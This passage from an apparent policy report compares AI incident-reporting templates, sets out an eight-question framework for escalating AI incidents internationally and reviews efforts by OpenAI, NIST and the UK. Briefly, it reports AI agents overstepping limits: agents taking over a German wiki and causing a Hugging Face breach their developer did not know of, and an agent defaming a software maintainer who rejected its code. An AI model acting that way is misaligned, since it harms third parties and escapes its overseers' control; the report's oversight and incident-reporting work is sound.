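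A bank that operates in ten countries may therefore still have to apply ten triggers, but it could fill in the same fields each time. It is too early to know how many authorities will use the format. No one has yet published a common trigger, and the format was probably published because no authority had to give up any power to agree to it.

### A common form for AI incidents

The Financial Stability Board's approach would transfer well to AI, where reporting forms differ even on simple points. Sidhu and colleagues compared the European Commission's reporting template with proposals from the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

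| Subject | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Identifiers such as serial numbers and software versions | How and where people used it, and how autonomous it was | Technical documents, such as model cards |
| The cause | A brief first account, with root causes left to the final report | Detailed categories from the start, such as misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the start |
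| The people affected | Mainly users | A wider range, including children, trade unions and businesses | Not compared |

Even dates can be ambiguous. The Commission asks for an incident's "end date" without defining it, so one company might give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and that authorities give every first report a reference number so later reports can be linked to it.

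A reference number shared across borders would be especially useful. In the invented Antwerp case, five offices receive reports on the same death, with no simple way of knowing that they concern one event. If the developer put the same number on every report, nobody would count the death five times. The American agencies could add the number without any change to their laws if it were optional. None of this would bring in reports on events the law doesn't cover.

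### When to tell other countries

Gomez and colleagues address how to decide, once a report has arrived, whether an incident needs an international response. They propose that other countries should become involved only where a national response is insufficient. Their framework sorts each incident into one of three outcomes: "escalate" mobilises other countries, "alert" offers them information or asks for help, and "discard" means no international action.

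They reviewed the AI Act, the Code of Practice, California's law and the incident regimes of other fields, from public health to industrial safety. They kept the criteria that mattered to the decision, had some precedent, and looked usable with the limited information available early in an incident. The result is eight questions, asked in order.

| | Question | Effect of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | Continue, and record how confident the answer is |
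| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue; the framework proposes no excluded fields |
| 3 | Has a model given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, have thieves taken a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment, or is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or stop the system? | Escalate at once |
| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? | Assess their combined harm |
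| 5 | Has harm in any category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate |
| 6 | Has harm spread across borders, or could it? | Escalate or alert, depending on what containment requires |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate |
| 8 | Has a near miss that could have been severe revealed a weakness that other systems may share? | Alert |

Some of these questions have close precedents. The third works like the rule in the International Health Regulations that countries must always notify the World Health Organization of smallpox, SARS and two other diseases. The fourth resembles the EU's rules for banks, which treat small technical failures as one major incident if they occur within six months and share an apparent cause. Gomez and colleagues use shorter windows of about 30 to 90 days, depending on the kind of cause.

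They then applied the questions to ten documented incidents and invented variations on them. Five of the documented incidents led to escalation, including hacking by a state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code, and a flood of sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok. Two led to alerts: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and an agent that publicly defamed a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The framework discarded the other three: a foiled ricin plot in which AI's role was unknown, reports of military targeting by AI in Gaza, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada.

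The framework's questions worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was easy to trace. The deepfake case was harder to assess because each image alone looked like a moderate harm, and the severity scale could not give extra weight to the children among the victims. Gomez and colleagues give two accounts of why the case escalated. In one passage, the combined harm passed the severity test, while in another it didn't, and the case escalated because of its spread across borders. Officials using the framework under pressure could disagree in the same way.

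Psychological harm from chatbots is continuous and worldwide, so it would always require a response under the sixth question. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating only when the rate rises abnormally, as bank supervisors do with fraud losses, but there is no agreed normal rate.

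A Russian influence campaign showed the limits of company reports, because three of the four linked incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors connected the incidents, sometimes years later, when the framework's time windows would have closed.

Discarding a case because it was military was also inconsistent with the framework, which proposes no excluded fields. The same people wrote the questions, chose the incidents and judged the answers, with no independent panel and no agreed set of right answers. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of how often the criteria would be right, though it is good evidence of where they fail.

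The paper's questions can also be applied to the Hugging Face breach, which happened later. During the attack, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible, so it could hardly have confirmed that it could stop them. Under the third question, this would have called for immediate escalation, but only if somebody had known enough to ask it. After the attack, the breach would probably have led to at least an alert, because other developers run similar tests and could have the same weakness.

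Escalation criteria are in one respect easier to share than a trigger, because officials apply them and no company's legal duties change. The school shooting shows why the two should stay separate, since a case can be urgent for the local police but need no international response. But officials can apply the criteria only to events that somebody has reported. In California, an uncontained theft of weights would meet the third question on the day it happened, but the state might not hear about it. Gomez and colleagues also leave open which institution would receive an escalated case.

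### Efforts under way

OpenAI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the British government are each working on part of the problem.

When OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had taken over the German wiki, it said the industry should agree on standards for reporting such events and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. According to The Next Web, the main question is whether that framework will set a threshold for misaligned behaviour that does no damage. No statute in force does this well. If a company published a clear threshold, legislators could borrow its wording, and other developers could adopt it without waiting for a law. But the company would be writing its own rule, and nobody could be fined for breaking it unless a law adopted it.

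NIST's work so far, including its voluntary guidance from October on incidents in AI training, is more about practice than definitions. According to Wei and Heim, earlier bills in Congress would have had NIST set up or explore a voluntary reporting system, but none had become law when they wrote. Guidance from NIST is probably the easiest route to common American wording, because agencies and companies already use its cybersecurity framework. The guidance could include a standard form and a list of example events. But only a legislature or a regulator with the power to make rules can decide which events a company must report.

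On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents among other subjects. The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so its members are unlikely to agree on a common trigger for reporting. A common format is more realistic. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board at its London summit in 2009, and a similar body for AI could write a reporting form and a glossary while members kept their own laws.

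The compact could also include a short list of events that governments agree to report to one another within a day, as they do with smallpox. Uncontained theft of a frontier model's weights would be a good first entry. Signatories would then have a reason to make their own developers report such thefts, because they can only warn other governments about thefts they know of.
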